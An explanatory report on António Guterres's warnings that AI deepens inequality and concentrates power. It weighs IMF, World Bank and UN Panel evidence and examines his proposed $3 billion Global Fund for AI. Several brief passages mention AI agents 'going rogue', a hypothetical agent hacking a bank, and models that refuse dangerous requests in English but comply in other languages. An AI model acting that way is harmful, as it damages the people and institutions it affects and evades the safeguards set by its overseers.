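# António Guterres on AI, inequality, the Global South and concentration of power

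## What does Guterres say AI is doing to inequality and power?

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, became UN Secretary-General in January 2017, and his second term ends on 31 December 2026. In his first year he told the 193-member General Assembly that artificial intelligence had "spectacular" potential but could also upset jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies", according to a timeline in UN News' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Three leaders raised concerns about AI at the Assembly that year. In September 2026, 135 did, according to UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). By then Guterres was arguing more specifically that AI may widen the gap between rich and poor countries and is concentrating power in a few companies and states.

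Guterres's office gives him little power of his own, so when he speaks about AI, he is nearly always asking others to act. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General is the organisation's chief administrative officer. He can make proposals, convene meetings and expert groups, publish reports, and bring threats to peace before the Security Council, but he cannot vote, tax or legislate. Member states vote, and even their General Assembly resolutions on matters such as AI are only recommendations. He also depends on these states for money. In January 2026, Guterres (2026) called the UN's financial situation "totally unsustainable" in *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly* and told governments either to pay what they owe or to overhaul the financial rules. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) described his decade in office as an attempt to make the UN a forum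 for governing new technologies while the major powers increasingly bypassed it.

Guterres repeatedly refers to three UN arrangements. The first is the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, including AI, that member states adopted in September 2024. The Compact led to the other two. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and Guterres announced its 40 members in February 2026 in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting for all countries, first held in Geneva in July 2026, with the next in New York in May 2027. None of the three can give orders to governments or companies.

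### Access, voice and power

Guterres often runs three complaints together in a single passage, though they rest on different premises.

One of his arguments is about access. He said at the Geneva Dialogue that AI, used well and shared widely, "could compress decades of development into years". But to benefit, a country needs data, trained people, investment and compute, meaning the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that AI models run on. Many developing countries still lack basics such as compute and data, he told a summit in New Delhi in September 2026, according to a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, *BM Genel Sekreteri Guterres'ten, yapay zeka alanındaki uçurumun küresel eşitsizlikleri artırabileceği uyarısı*. If this is right, the countries already equipped pull further ahead, and what he calls the AI divide grows. The conclusion also assumes that the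 gap will last, which he tends to leave unstated. Mobile phones came late to poor countries but then quickly became cheap. If AI took the same course, a late start might do fairly little harm.

Guterres also objects to how few countries take part in setting the rules. He believes that countries exposed to the technology should have a say in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). In remarks that allAfrica (2026) carried from the UN's news service, he said in November that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That cannot be literally true, because the whole Assembly had adopted the Compact, with its provisions on AI, less than two years before. He presumably meant smaller forums, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, in which a limited set of governments has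 worked out AI principles. The number is still striking on that reading, since 111 countries are well over half of the UN's membership.

Guterres is also concerned about power. A few companies in a few countries control the most capable AI systems. Whoever controls them gains influence over economies, information and politics, and the institutions that should hold them to account are too weak or too slow to do it. This concern would apply even if every country were rich and every citizen had access to AI.

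Access and concentration are different problems, and a remedy for one may leave the other untouched. Suppose donors bought every health ministry in Africa a subscription to the best American or Chinese model. The access problem would shrink, but dozens more governments would depend on the handful of firms selling the subscriptions. Or suppose twenty new AI firms started in California and ended the dominance of the present leaders. Concentration would fall, but Malawi would have no more chips than before. Guterres does not always keep the two problems apart. In Shanghai in July 2026 he asked whether AI would "concentrate power or expand opportunity", in the words of UN News' *Guterres* (2026), as if these were alternatives, though AI could easily do both. He came closest to addressing the two problems together in February 2025, when he spoke in *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*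 of making nations "not just users, but active participants". That kind of access would bring some independence, but it costs far more to provide than a subscription.

### From Davos to Paris

The weight Guterres gives to each complaint has shifted considerably. In his January 2024 speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos, *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing*, he named the "runaway development of artificial intelligence" alongside climate change as a serious and even existential threat. He spent half a sentence on inequality, citing a new warning from the International Monetary Fund that AI would very likely make it worse. He also spent a sentence on companies, saying that some powerful ones were "already pursuing profits with a clear disregard for human rights", privacy and social impact.

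That last charge is about conduct, which companies could change. He did not yet treat the amount of power they held as a problem in itself. He told the executives in front of him that the private sector was ahead on AI expertise and resources, and that he needed their "full engagement" in designing a way to govern AI. He claimed a "central convening role" for the UN and wanted a systematic effort to increase access for developing economies. The speech also has a passage on extreme wealth, which cites an Oxfam estimate that the five richest men had more than doubled their fortunes since 2020, but that passage does not mention AI.

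A year later, on 22 January 2025, Guterres returned to the World Economic Forum with an address that the United Nations (2025) billed as a call to deal with two existential threats, climate and ungoverned AI. In *Secretary-General's Special Address at the World Economic Forum*, he explained the link between AI and inequality more fully than before, saying that AI could deepen inequality "by excluding those without the resources or tools to benefit from its promise". He proposed cheap internet, digital literacy, infrastructure, and help for developing countries in using AI to grow small businesses and improve public services. This is almost purely the access argument, though he also offered a little voice through the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, which were then only plans. He again treated AI companies as partners. In the same speech he told the fossil fuel industry that it was on the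 wrong side of history, but he said nothing comparable to the technology firms.

Twenty days later Guterres spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, whose closing statement the United States declined to sign. His tone had changed, and he now said that AI's power "sits in the hands of a few". He said some companies and countries were racing ahead with record investments while most developing nations were "left out in the cold", and that the growing concentration of AI capabilities could deepen divisions between states. He also warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

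This short text contains all three complaints, which is probably why it is the best single statement of his position. On access, he asked for digital infrastructure on an unprecedented scale and for a global network for capacity-building, the UN's term for helping a country gain the skills, equipment and institutions to do something itself. On voice, he presented the Dialogue as the place where every country could help shape AI's future. On control, he closed by asking who decides which problems AI should solve, who benefits most, and who "bears the cost of its mistakes". He described both companies and countries as racing ahead, but he framed the concentration of power mainly as a matter between countries, and the harm he named was geopolitical. The idea that companies were taking power from governments came later. He could not create the Scientific Panel himself, because only the member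 states could, so he urged everyone to support its creation. The General Assembly created it later that year.

### The sharper claims of 2026

Guterres was due to give a special address at Davos on 21 January 2026 but cancelled the day before because of a bad cold, according to Reuters' *UN chief Guterres cancels Davos trip due to bad cold, spokesperson says* (2026). The United Nations' own log, *Activities of Secretary-General in Switzerland, 18-20 January*, also records the cancellation. A third Davos speech would have been the clearest way to see how his message to business had changed. Without it, one has to compare speeches to different audiences, and some of the hardening in his message may reflect who was listening.

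In 2024 Guterres treated extreme wealth and AI as separate topics, but when he spoke to the General Assembly on 15 January, AI was his leading example of what extreme wealth can do. He said the richest one percent held 43 percent of the world's financial assets, and the 500 richest people had added $2.2 trillion to their fortunes in the previous year. The wealthiest and "the companies they control", he said, were shaping economies, information and even the rules. He then said, "Look no further than artificial intelligence". He called the concentration of power and wealth "morally indefensible" and a danger to the UN Charter itself. His figures cover wealth of every kind, and he gave no estimate of how much of it comes from AI, so they support his worry about rich people in general better than his worry about AI.

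In February, Guterres told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that AI's future could not be left to "a handful of countries" or "the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He returned to the city on 13 September for the summit of BRICS, the bloc of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He said there that AI's "power sits with a few companies, in a few countries", one of which, China, is a BRICS member. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) quotes him as saying that, left unchecked, the AI divide would widen every other divide, in income, opportunity, security and sovereignty. In the same speech he welcomed the spread of economic weight towards emerging economies and said that a multipolar world "helps bring balance and equity". If economic weight is spreading among countries while AI capability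 is concentrating in a few, then either AI will reverse that spread, as he fears, or AI capability matters less to a country's fortunes than he supposes.

Three days later, at a press conference before the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". At Davos in 2025 he had named AI and climate as new threats alongside the older nuclear one, so he was now treating inequality as a threat equal to AI rather than a consequence of it. He gave almost half of his remarks to AI, according to UN News' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Much of that was about safety. He argued that voluntary pauses in AI development would fail if only a few countries took part, and that the world could not risk "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

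Guterres centred his last address to the Assembly, on 22 September, on four tests of power: power over war and peace, the power behind climate chaos, the power that AI unleashes, and power that concentrates wealth and drives inequality (Associated Press, *UN chief says power has polarized the world*, ABC News, 2026). *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines* (Louis, 2026) quotes him describing an "extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few private corporations and individuals, whose reach covered politics, economies, information and civic life. He also said people were "handing over power to machines", by which he meant AI agents going rogue and weapons that select their own targets.

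Within ten days, he had described power as something a few countries hold over the rest, something companies are taking from governments, and something humans are giving up to software. These problems call for different remedies. If a couple of states dominate, the others need to catch up or the leading states need to accept limits. If companies are taking power from governments, governments need to become stronger, including those of the leading states. He did not say which problem worried him most.

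At Cairo University on 26 October, Guterres said that AI could concentrate power and wealth in the hands of a few and deepen inequality within countries as well as between them, and that labour markets could change faster than societies can adapt, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate's *جوتيريش* (2026). His earlier speeches had mostly passed over this. The warning concerns workers and owners in rich countries too, and even a generous fund for chips and training in poor countries would not address inequality within the United States or Germany.

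### Bridgetown, and the link with safety

Guterres made his strongest statement on 23 November in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados, where the UN and the Barbadian government held a special summit on AI safety. He told reporters that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". In a public conversation with the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, he said that power used to shift among countries but was now moving from states and governing institutions "to a small number of companies and persons". He said the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were not equipped for this change. He also said, according to allAfrica, that two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity to turn AI into weapons, so the concern about rivalry between states remained.

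Guterres's claim that this is the biggest transfer of power in history is better read as a forecast, or as emphasis, than as a finding. He offered no measure of power by which to compare it with, say, the end of the European empires, and the wording had grown to this from "extraordinary" in two months. Mottley more or less supplied an objection when she said that nothing will curb this build-up of power unless governments are prepared to pass laws and regulations, though she also warned that "the horse has already bolted". If a law could still rein in the companies, then states have kept a good deal of power and are choosing not to use it, rather than having lost it.

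For a small state, the difference may matter little in practice. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested in a video message that AI companies should have to accept a set of security principles as a condition of market access. The European Union can make that threat credibly, but Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company could give up their custom with little loss. Mottley's proposals concerned purchase terms. She agreed that a leading AI lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, which she wanted written in as "a condition of the sale". A buyer that small probably could not get such terms on its own, though many small buyers acting together might.

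Bridgetown is also where Guterres linked inequality to safety most explicitly. The reasoning is roughly that a few companies develop powerful systems in a few places, while people everywhere use them or suffer the effects when they fail. Yet the ability to manage the risks "remains deeply unequal", as he said in opening the summit. A country without its own testers has to trust tests that somebody else designed for other users. That trust may be misplaced, since AI models still perform far worse in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in another language, and the failure goes unnoticed until someone tests for it. Mottley concluded that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people, as 谭 (2026) reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* for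 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

This seems the most persuasive part of his case, because it does not rely on generosity. Even a rich country indifferent to development in Africa or the Caribbean has some reason to want flaws found there before they cause harm elsewhere. In Geneva he had said that if governments share the same tests and risk measures, and settle who answers for failures, then "safety travels with the technology". In Bridgetown he asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise apply it. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so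 that countries could learn from one another's accidents.

Testing is useful but limited. A Barbadian institute that found a model unsafe in the local creole would still need the developer to fix the fault or the government to refuse the product, so safety also depends on who has the power to act. The summit's other proposals mostly dealt with access. Participants suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs. The closing call to action urged the private sector, among others, to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, a loose political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Guterres therefore hopes that the companies he accuses of amassing too much power will help pay for the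 remedy.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread, especially in the Global South, needed to speed up. Faster adoption would widen access, as Guterres wants, and bring Microsoft customers. It would also put more systems into countries that cannot yet test them, the risk Guterres had been warning about. He said the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Applying that rule country by country would slow adoption in the places he most wants AI to reach, unless testing capacity was in place first.

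## Does the evidence bear out his warnings?

Guterres makes three claims that can be checked: AI widens income gaps between countries, a few firms and states hold most AI capability, and power is passing from states to companies.

### Income gaps between countries

The warning that Guterres cited at Davos in January 2024 came from a study by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff. The IMF put the share of jobs that AI would affect at 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries, according to ANSA's *Big Tech profits from AI with disregard for rights* (2024). These figures at first seem to weaken his warning, since rich countries have the largest share of affected jobs.

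They measure exposure, though, not job losses. Slides by Tavares, one of the study's co-authors, outline the method. IMF staff gave every occupation two scores from earlier research. One, from 2021, rates how far the work overlaps with what AI can do. The other rates complementarity, roughly how likely AI is to help the worker rather than replace them. The staff then used labour force surveys from countries including the United States, Britain, India, Brazil and South Africa to count the people in high-exposure occupations. That group can include both surgeons, whose work AI might improve, and telemarketers, whom it might make redundant.

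An occupation counts as highly exposed if its score is above the median, so about half of all occupations qualify by definition. The 60 percent figure therefore reflects the mix of jobs in rich countries, which have more office work and less farming, and it would stay the same if AI became twice as good at everything.

AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries even though poor countries are less exposed to it. If AI raised output by 10 percent in every exposed job and changed nothing elsewhere, output would rise by about 6 percent in advanced economies and 2.6 percent in low-income ones, so the gap would grow without anyone losing a job. If AI instead eliminated a tenth of the exposed jobs and produced nothing in return, rich countries would lose more and the gap would shrink. The exposure figures are consistent with both outcomes, so they don't show whether AI will widen or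 narrow the gap.

In *Gen-AI* (2024), the IMF's Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues worried that the gap between rich and poor countries could widen, mainly because poor countries are less ready to use AI. They urged poorer countries to put digital infrastructure and skills first. They also expected returns to capital to increase wealth inequality, but added that incomes could surge for most workers if the productivity gains were large enough. Guterres passed on the warning without that qualification.

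Newer World Bank findings are more encouraging. Generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, less than a third of the share in rich countries, according to the Bank's August 2026 announcement in Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). AI could also meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026). That is between three and four times the share at risk. The drop from the IMF's 26 or 40 percent to 4.5 percent should not be read as an improvement since 2024, because being at risk of automation is a much narrower category than the IMF's exposure.

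The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) says developing countries could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided their governments quickly close the gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. That is a big condition, because those gaps are a good part of what makes a country poor. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Bank's own WBG Institute, warns that the same gaps "could widen existing inequalities". The Bank and Guterres seem to agree on how AI could widen inequality and differ mostly in tone.

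These are all projections, and they vary enormously. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites estimates that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years, others that it will add 5 to 7 percent to output, and a full-automation scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. Studies of actual employment differ even between rich countries. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15 percent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect.

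Research on poor countries is thinner still. Most studies cover the United States, Europe, English-language uses and formal work, and the Panel cautions that policy built on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. With so little data from those places, probably no one can yet show that AI has widened the gap between rich and poor countries. A lack of visible effects would not be very reassuring either, because they may come later. Factories had electricity for decades before productivity clearly rose, because their owners first had to redesign them around electric motors.

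### What access does for poor countries

Health care provides some of the best evidence that AI could narrow the gap instead. Studies in Kenya found that clinical AI support in English improved outcomes, according to the Panel, and health workers in Rwanda responded well to a similar tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. Neither country had to build its own leading model first. Locally adapted tools can even outperform imported ones. An assistant in one national health app reached 93 percent accuracy in first-line triage, against 85 percent for a comparable foreign product. Raising national income would take much more than better clinical care, though.

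In schools, the effects of AI depend heavily on the tool's design. The Panel describes a 2025 trial with nearly a thousand secondary students in Türkiye. An ordinary chatbot improved performance on practice problems by 48 percent, and a tutor built around guided hints improved it by 127 percent. When the researchers tested the students later, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed.

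Some developing countries are also adopting AI faster than talk of a divide would suggest. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* surveyed 60 economies and found governments innovating with AI at every income level, often informally and before any official guidance. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and an existing care network made sure that patients got follow-up treatment, which many would otherwise have gone without. But adoption across the Global South as a whole still lags far behind the North, according to the Panel, and a quarter of the world's people remain offline.

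For those who do get online, language is often the next obstacle. Guterres said in Bridgetown that AI performs less well and less safely in many languages, a finding from a capacity-building brief that the Panel had just published. Countries can check for such gaps with evaluation sets that native speakers help to develop, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but by one estimate in the July report, just over 1,000 have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI. Safeguards may also fail to fit local habits. For instance, a scam in East Africa might use a local language and mobile money platforms, a combination that a safety team in California may never have thought to test.

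Defences against cyberattacks are even more uneven. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which deal with attacks and breaches, while low-income countries have six. UN News reported these figures, which Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, took from the World Development Report 2026. The raw count exaggerates the gap a little, because there are roughly three times as many high-income countries and they have more computers to defend, but these differences cannot explain a ratio of more than eighty to one. A poor country that adopts AI quickly, as Microsoft's president urged in Bridgetown, takes on risks that it has almost no specialists to handle.

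The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) takes a middle position. It mainly argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building "trillion-dollar, all-purpose models", but must adapt the tools they import to local languages, institutions and data. The Bank favours "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work by text message or voice call on a basic phone. If the Bank is right, unequal capacity will hold poor countries back, as Guterres says, but the capacity they need first is cheaper than his talk of a race might suggest.

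### Who has the chips, the money and the models

There are direct counts of how concentrated AI is. In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had 10 percent, according to the Panel. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13, so almost nine in ten came from two countries. Neither count is exact, but the errors would have to be very large to change the overall pattern. The model count depends on someone's judgment of which models are notable. The compute count leaves out secret clusters and goes by location, so a data centre that an American company runs in Norway counts as Norwegian, and the share under American control may exceed 75 percent.

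Investment is similarly concentrated. The Panel gives a projection of $770 billion for capital spending in 2026 by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, up from about $150 billion in 2023 and around three times what the rest of the world spends. That averages more than $150 billion per company, an investment budget that very few governments could match. Some of the money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

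Guterres's claim that the concentration is growing is less certain. Shares for a single year can't show a trend. The fivefold rise in spending by five American companies makes growth likely, but their share grew only if everyone else's spending rose more slowly.

His picture of a few dominant countries also leaves out some of the companies on which advanced chips depend. Three companies each have 80 percent or more of their global market: ASML of the Netherlands, whose machines print the most advanced chips; TSMC of Taiwan, which makes the chips; and Nvidia of the United States, which designs them. The supply chain is thus even more concentrated than the speeches imply, but two of the three companies are based outside both the United States and China.

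The main counter-argument is that anyone can download some very good models for free. Developers of these open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can run and adapt the models. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models, but that lag hardly matters to a health ministry that wants to translate leaflets or sort patient records. The ministry can keep its data at home, and the developer cannot cut it off. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel argued in its November brief that countries can successfully adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data.

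With open-weight models, poor countries can use advanced AI without building a frontier model themselves. These models do less to address Guterres's concern about concentration, because they spread the use of AI much more widely than the ability to make it. The best ones come from China, one of the two countries already leading in AI, and the labs there have no obligation to keep releasing them for free. Countries that rent the computing power to run them will often rent it from one of the three largest cloud providers, which together have over 60 percent of the market. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot monitor misuse or intervene.

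Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that developing countries feared AI was moving so fast that they "may not be able to recover". He also thought AI could be "a great equalizer" for many of them. Cheap open models make catching up look more feasible for countries that only want to use AI well, but they do little for those that want to build their own frontier models.

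### From states to companies

Showing that power has shifted from governments to companies requires comparing who held it before and after. Persuasive evidence might be a company defying a government that had tried to stop it, a government dropping a policy because a supplier threatened to leave, or companies making decisions that states used to make. A company's size is not enough to show such a shift, since a huge company can still obey the law.

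The limited evidence mostly concerns who makes decisions about AI. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025, and the Panel concludes that many choices about training data, safeguards and release therefore "sit inside private firms". Those firms largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that the firms choose to share. Most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up.

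Probably the best single example in Guterres's favour dates from April 2026. Within weeks, advanced models such as Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, had found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Because attackers could exploit the same ability, the developers restricted access to selected organisations. Private companies therefore chose who would get the first chance to repair software that much of the world depends on. It is not obvious, however, that any state lost a power it had held before, since governments did not usually decide who received a new software tool.

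States also still use strong controls over AI, which makes it hard to argue that they are simply yielding power. Since 2022 the United States has limited which advanced AI chips Nvidia may sell to China. China requires companies to register chatbots with its regulator before offering them to the public. European Union law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Panel thinks national security concerns will probably restrict access to the most powerful models.

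Other governments have less to work with. UN News reported that 32 states and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the Paris Call for AI Security. Such calls are a sign that governments want more control than they have, perhaps because they have lost power or because they have never had any over a new technology.

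The second explanation is more likely for most countries. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in major discussions on governing AI. The Panel warns that countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. That would be a real loss of independence, but few small states had much say over the foreign software they used before. Some of the power also goes to the US and Chinese governments, which can give orders to the companies.

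A transfer of power may show up most clearly in tax revenue. If AI moves income from wages to the owners of a few firms, governments that rely on taxing labour will lose revenue, and with it some of their ability to govern. This is still only a scenario, but economists could track it country by country over the coming years.

The evidence best supports Guterres's claim that a few companies and countries hold most of AI's capability, although his claim that this concentration is growing needs better data. His warning about income gaps is a reasonable forecast that governments could still prove wrong. The claim he has pressed hardest in recent months, that states are losing power to companies, has the weakest support. It fits Barbados better than the United States or China, and even in Barbados it is hard to name a power that the government once had and has lost to companies.

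## How would his Global Fund for AI work, and who would pay?

Guterres's main practical proposal for narrowing the AI divide is a Global Fund for AI, which would help the least equipped countries get enough skills, data and computing power to start using AI. He wants $3 billion for it, all from voluntary contributions. More than two years after his advisers proposed the fund, it does not exist, and no government, company or foundation appears to have publicly pledged money to it.

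### From proposal to request

The idea came from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that Guterres set up in October 2023. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) recommended a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". None of the 100 largest computing clusters suited to training big models was in a developing country, but the advisers kept their aim modest because they did not want to promise poor countries equipment that even the richest ones struggled to get.

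The proposed fund would pay for computers shared by developers from several countries. Developers would book time on them, pay a fee towards their upkeep, and train small models or adapt open ones, for instance to teach farmers in their own language. The fund would also pay for safety-testing tools, and for good datasets in fields where no company expects to profit from collecting them.

Three days after the report came out, member states took up the idea cautiously in the Global Digital Compact. They asked Guterres for voluntary financing options that took his advisers' proposal into account, but did not ask for a fund. The United Nations lists one milestone on its page tracking this request, the delivery of a report, and marks it completed.

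Guterres's July 2025 United Nations report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), is still the fullest public account of how the fund would work. It suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. That September, at a meeting in New York to launch the Global Dialogue, Guterres said he would soon consult governments and possible funders about establishing the fund. On 19 February 2026, in New Delhi, he asked for $3 billion, the top of his range, and described himself as "encouraged by the General Assembly", which had at least encouraged him to consider financing.

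In his Geneva speech in July 2026, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he promised to send the Assembly his recommendations for the fund "shortly". Eleven days later, in Shanghai, he again promised them soon. It is unclear whether he has delivered them. In late September the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *News and Resources* page listed no donor and no report on the fund newer than A/79/966. An undated headline at the top of the page said he was calling for a global fund, which could refer to new recommendations or to one of his earlier appeals. In November the office's *Publications* page still featured the 2025 report.

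Neither page is a full record of UN documents, so the recommendations may exist. The lack of any visible pledge is stronger evidence that none was made, because both Guterres and the donor would have wanted to publicize one.

### What a country would get

In the 2025 report, Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, partly because a country's tier affects who might be willing to finance it.

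| Tier | Typical situation | Likeliest sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, few experts, usually no AI strategy | Aid, philanthropy, the country's own budget |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or ministries, pilots in health, schools or farming | Much the same as tier 0 |
| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized data centres, start-ups, a strategy in active use | Development banks, mixed public and private finance |
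| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use in business and public services, stable power, advanced cloud access | Mixed finance, with a larger private share |
| 4, "AI developers" | Its own large models and substantial domestic compute | Private investors and lenders |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1, because returns there are usually too low to attract private investors. Guterres thinks $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years, and help some others towards tier 2.

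To leave tier 0, a country needs what he calls a minimum irreducible AI capacity. This consists of some skills, compute and data, reusable existing models, a national strategy and collaboration with other countries. A national AI centre would look after the shared equipment and lead the training. With this capacity, a government could try out AI in its public services, write better-informed rules and follow international negotiations on standards, but it could not train a large model of its own.

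In 2024, the advisers mostly wanted to pay for things that many countries could share, such as computers, datasets and testing tools. Guterres's version gives more weight to equipping each country separately. This gives governments more independence but means buying many small sets of equipment, some of which may sit idle. The regional pools of chips that participants proposed in Bridgetown in November are closer to the advisers' original idea.

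He also assumes the minimum capacity will cost roughly the same everywhere at first. That seems doubtful, because his poorest tier probably includes both tiny islands and countries of more than 100 million people. A small expert team might serve Tuvalu well, but Ethiopia has far more clinics, schools and languages to cover.

In 2024, 59 percent of UN member states had no national AI strategy, and among the least developed countries the figure was 84 percent, according to Stanford University data in the United Nations report. But the lack of a strategy may not be the main thing holding these countries back. When the advisory body asked about 70 experts to rate thirteen barriers to AI in poorer countries, they rated weak infrastructure and lack of compute highest and lack of effective domestic policy second from last.

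Guterres suggests that the AI fund pay out money the same way as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Under that model, countries design their own health programmes, independent experts review the proposals, and the fund releases money as the countries reach agreed targets.

AI capacity has fewer targets that matter in themselves than health, where a programme can count the people it treats. A published strategy is easy to count, but a ministry could hire consultants to write one and receive the next payment without becoming any better at using AI. Paying for results such as a translation tool that clinics still use a year later would be better, though these take longer to appear and cost more to check. Countries starting from nothing would also need money before they had any results to show. Guterres partly allows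 for this by including ordinary grants, which give tier 0 countries a more predictable income.

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other interested parties, including representatives of the recipients, would guide the fund's decisions. Independent technical panels would assess investments, and an advisory group would hear from smaller donors and civil society without letting commercial interests dominate. The fund would make its contributions and decisions public and close once it had met its goals. Guterres mentions "balanced representation" when he adapts the health fund's model, but he does not specify how many seats the recipients would hold. This is an awkward gap, given his complaint that a few countries make the rules on AI.

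### Who might pay

Guterres expects the fund to rely mainly on donations from governments and philanthropies. He also suggests that a group of large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions.

Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower one. A shopping platform that sold $700 billion of goods a year would contribute between $70 million and $350 million. Its customers would hardly notice, as Guterres says, but its shareholders might mind that competitors outside the scheme were paying nothing.

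Guterres's precedent is the charge on airline tickets that helps finance Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, which is less than he now wants as a starting sum. France and other governments impose it by law, so an airline cannot gain an advantage by refusing to take part. Guterres could not propose a tax because member states had asked him only for voluntary options, but his scheme therefore lacks the compulsion that made the airline charge dependable. He suggests similar small donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, which would have the same weakness.

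Bonds could raise money faster. In the vaccine scheme he would copy, donor governments make legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank turns those promises into bonds, investors buy them, and the cash goes to immunisation straight away. The donors' later payments repay the investors. The scheme nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in its first five years.

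But bonds only bring forward money that donors must still promise to pay. They also suit vaccines better than computers, because a vaccine can protect a child for decades, while the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence warned that computing capacity can go out of date quickly. Guterres recommends the bonds especially for data centres, so donors could still be paying for chips long after operators had scrapped them.

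He also proposes debt swaps, in which a creditor cancels part of a country's debt and the country spends an equivalent sum on AI. He presents this as immediate relief for government budgets, but if a country must put all the money it saves into AI, it has no more to spend on anything else. More of the money stays in the country, though the government might have preferred to spend it on nurses. Development banks could supplement the fund's grants with loans, which poor countries would have to repay.

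### How much $3 billion would buy

In New Delhi, Guterres said that $3 billion was less than one percent of the annual revenue of "a single tech company". This is true of companies with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon, Apple and Alphabet, but not of the specialist AI labs, which earn far less. A very rich company could afford the fund, but his plan relies mainly on governments and philanthropies, several of which have much tighter budgets.

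The sum equals about a day and a half of the projected 2026 capital spending of five large American companies in the industry.

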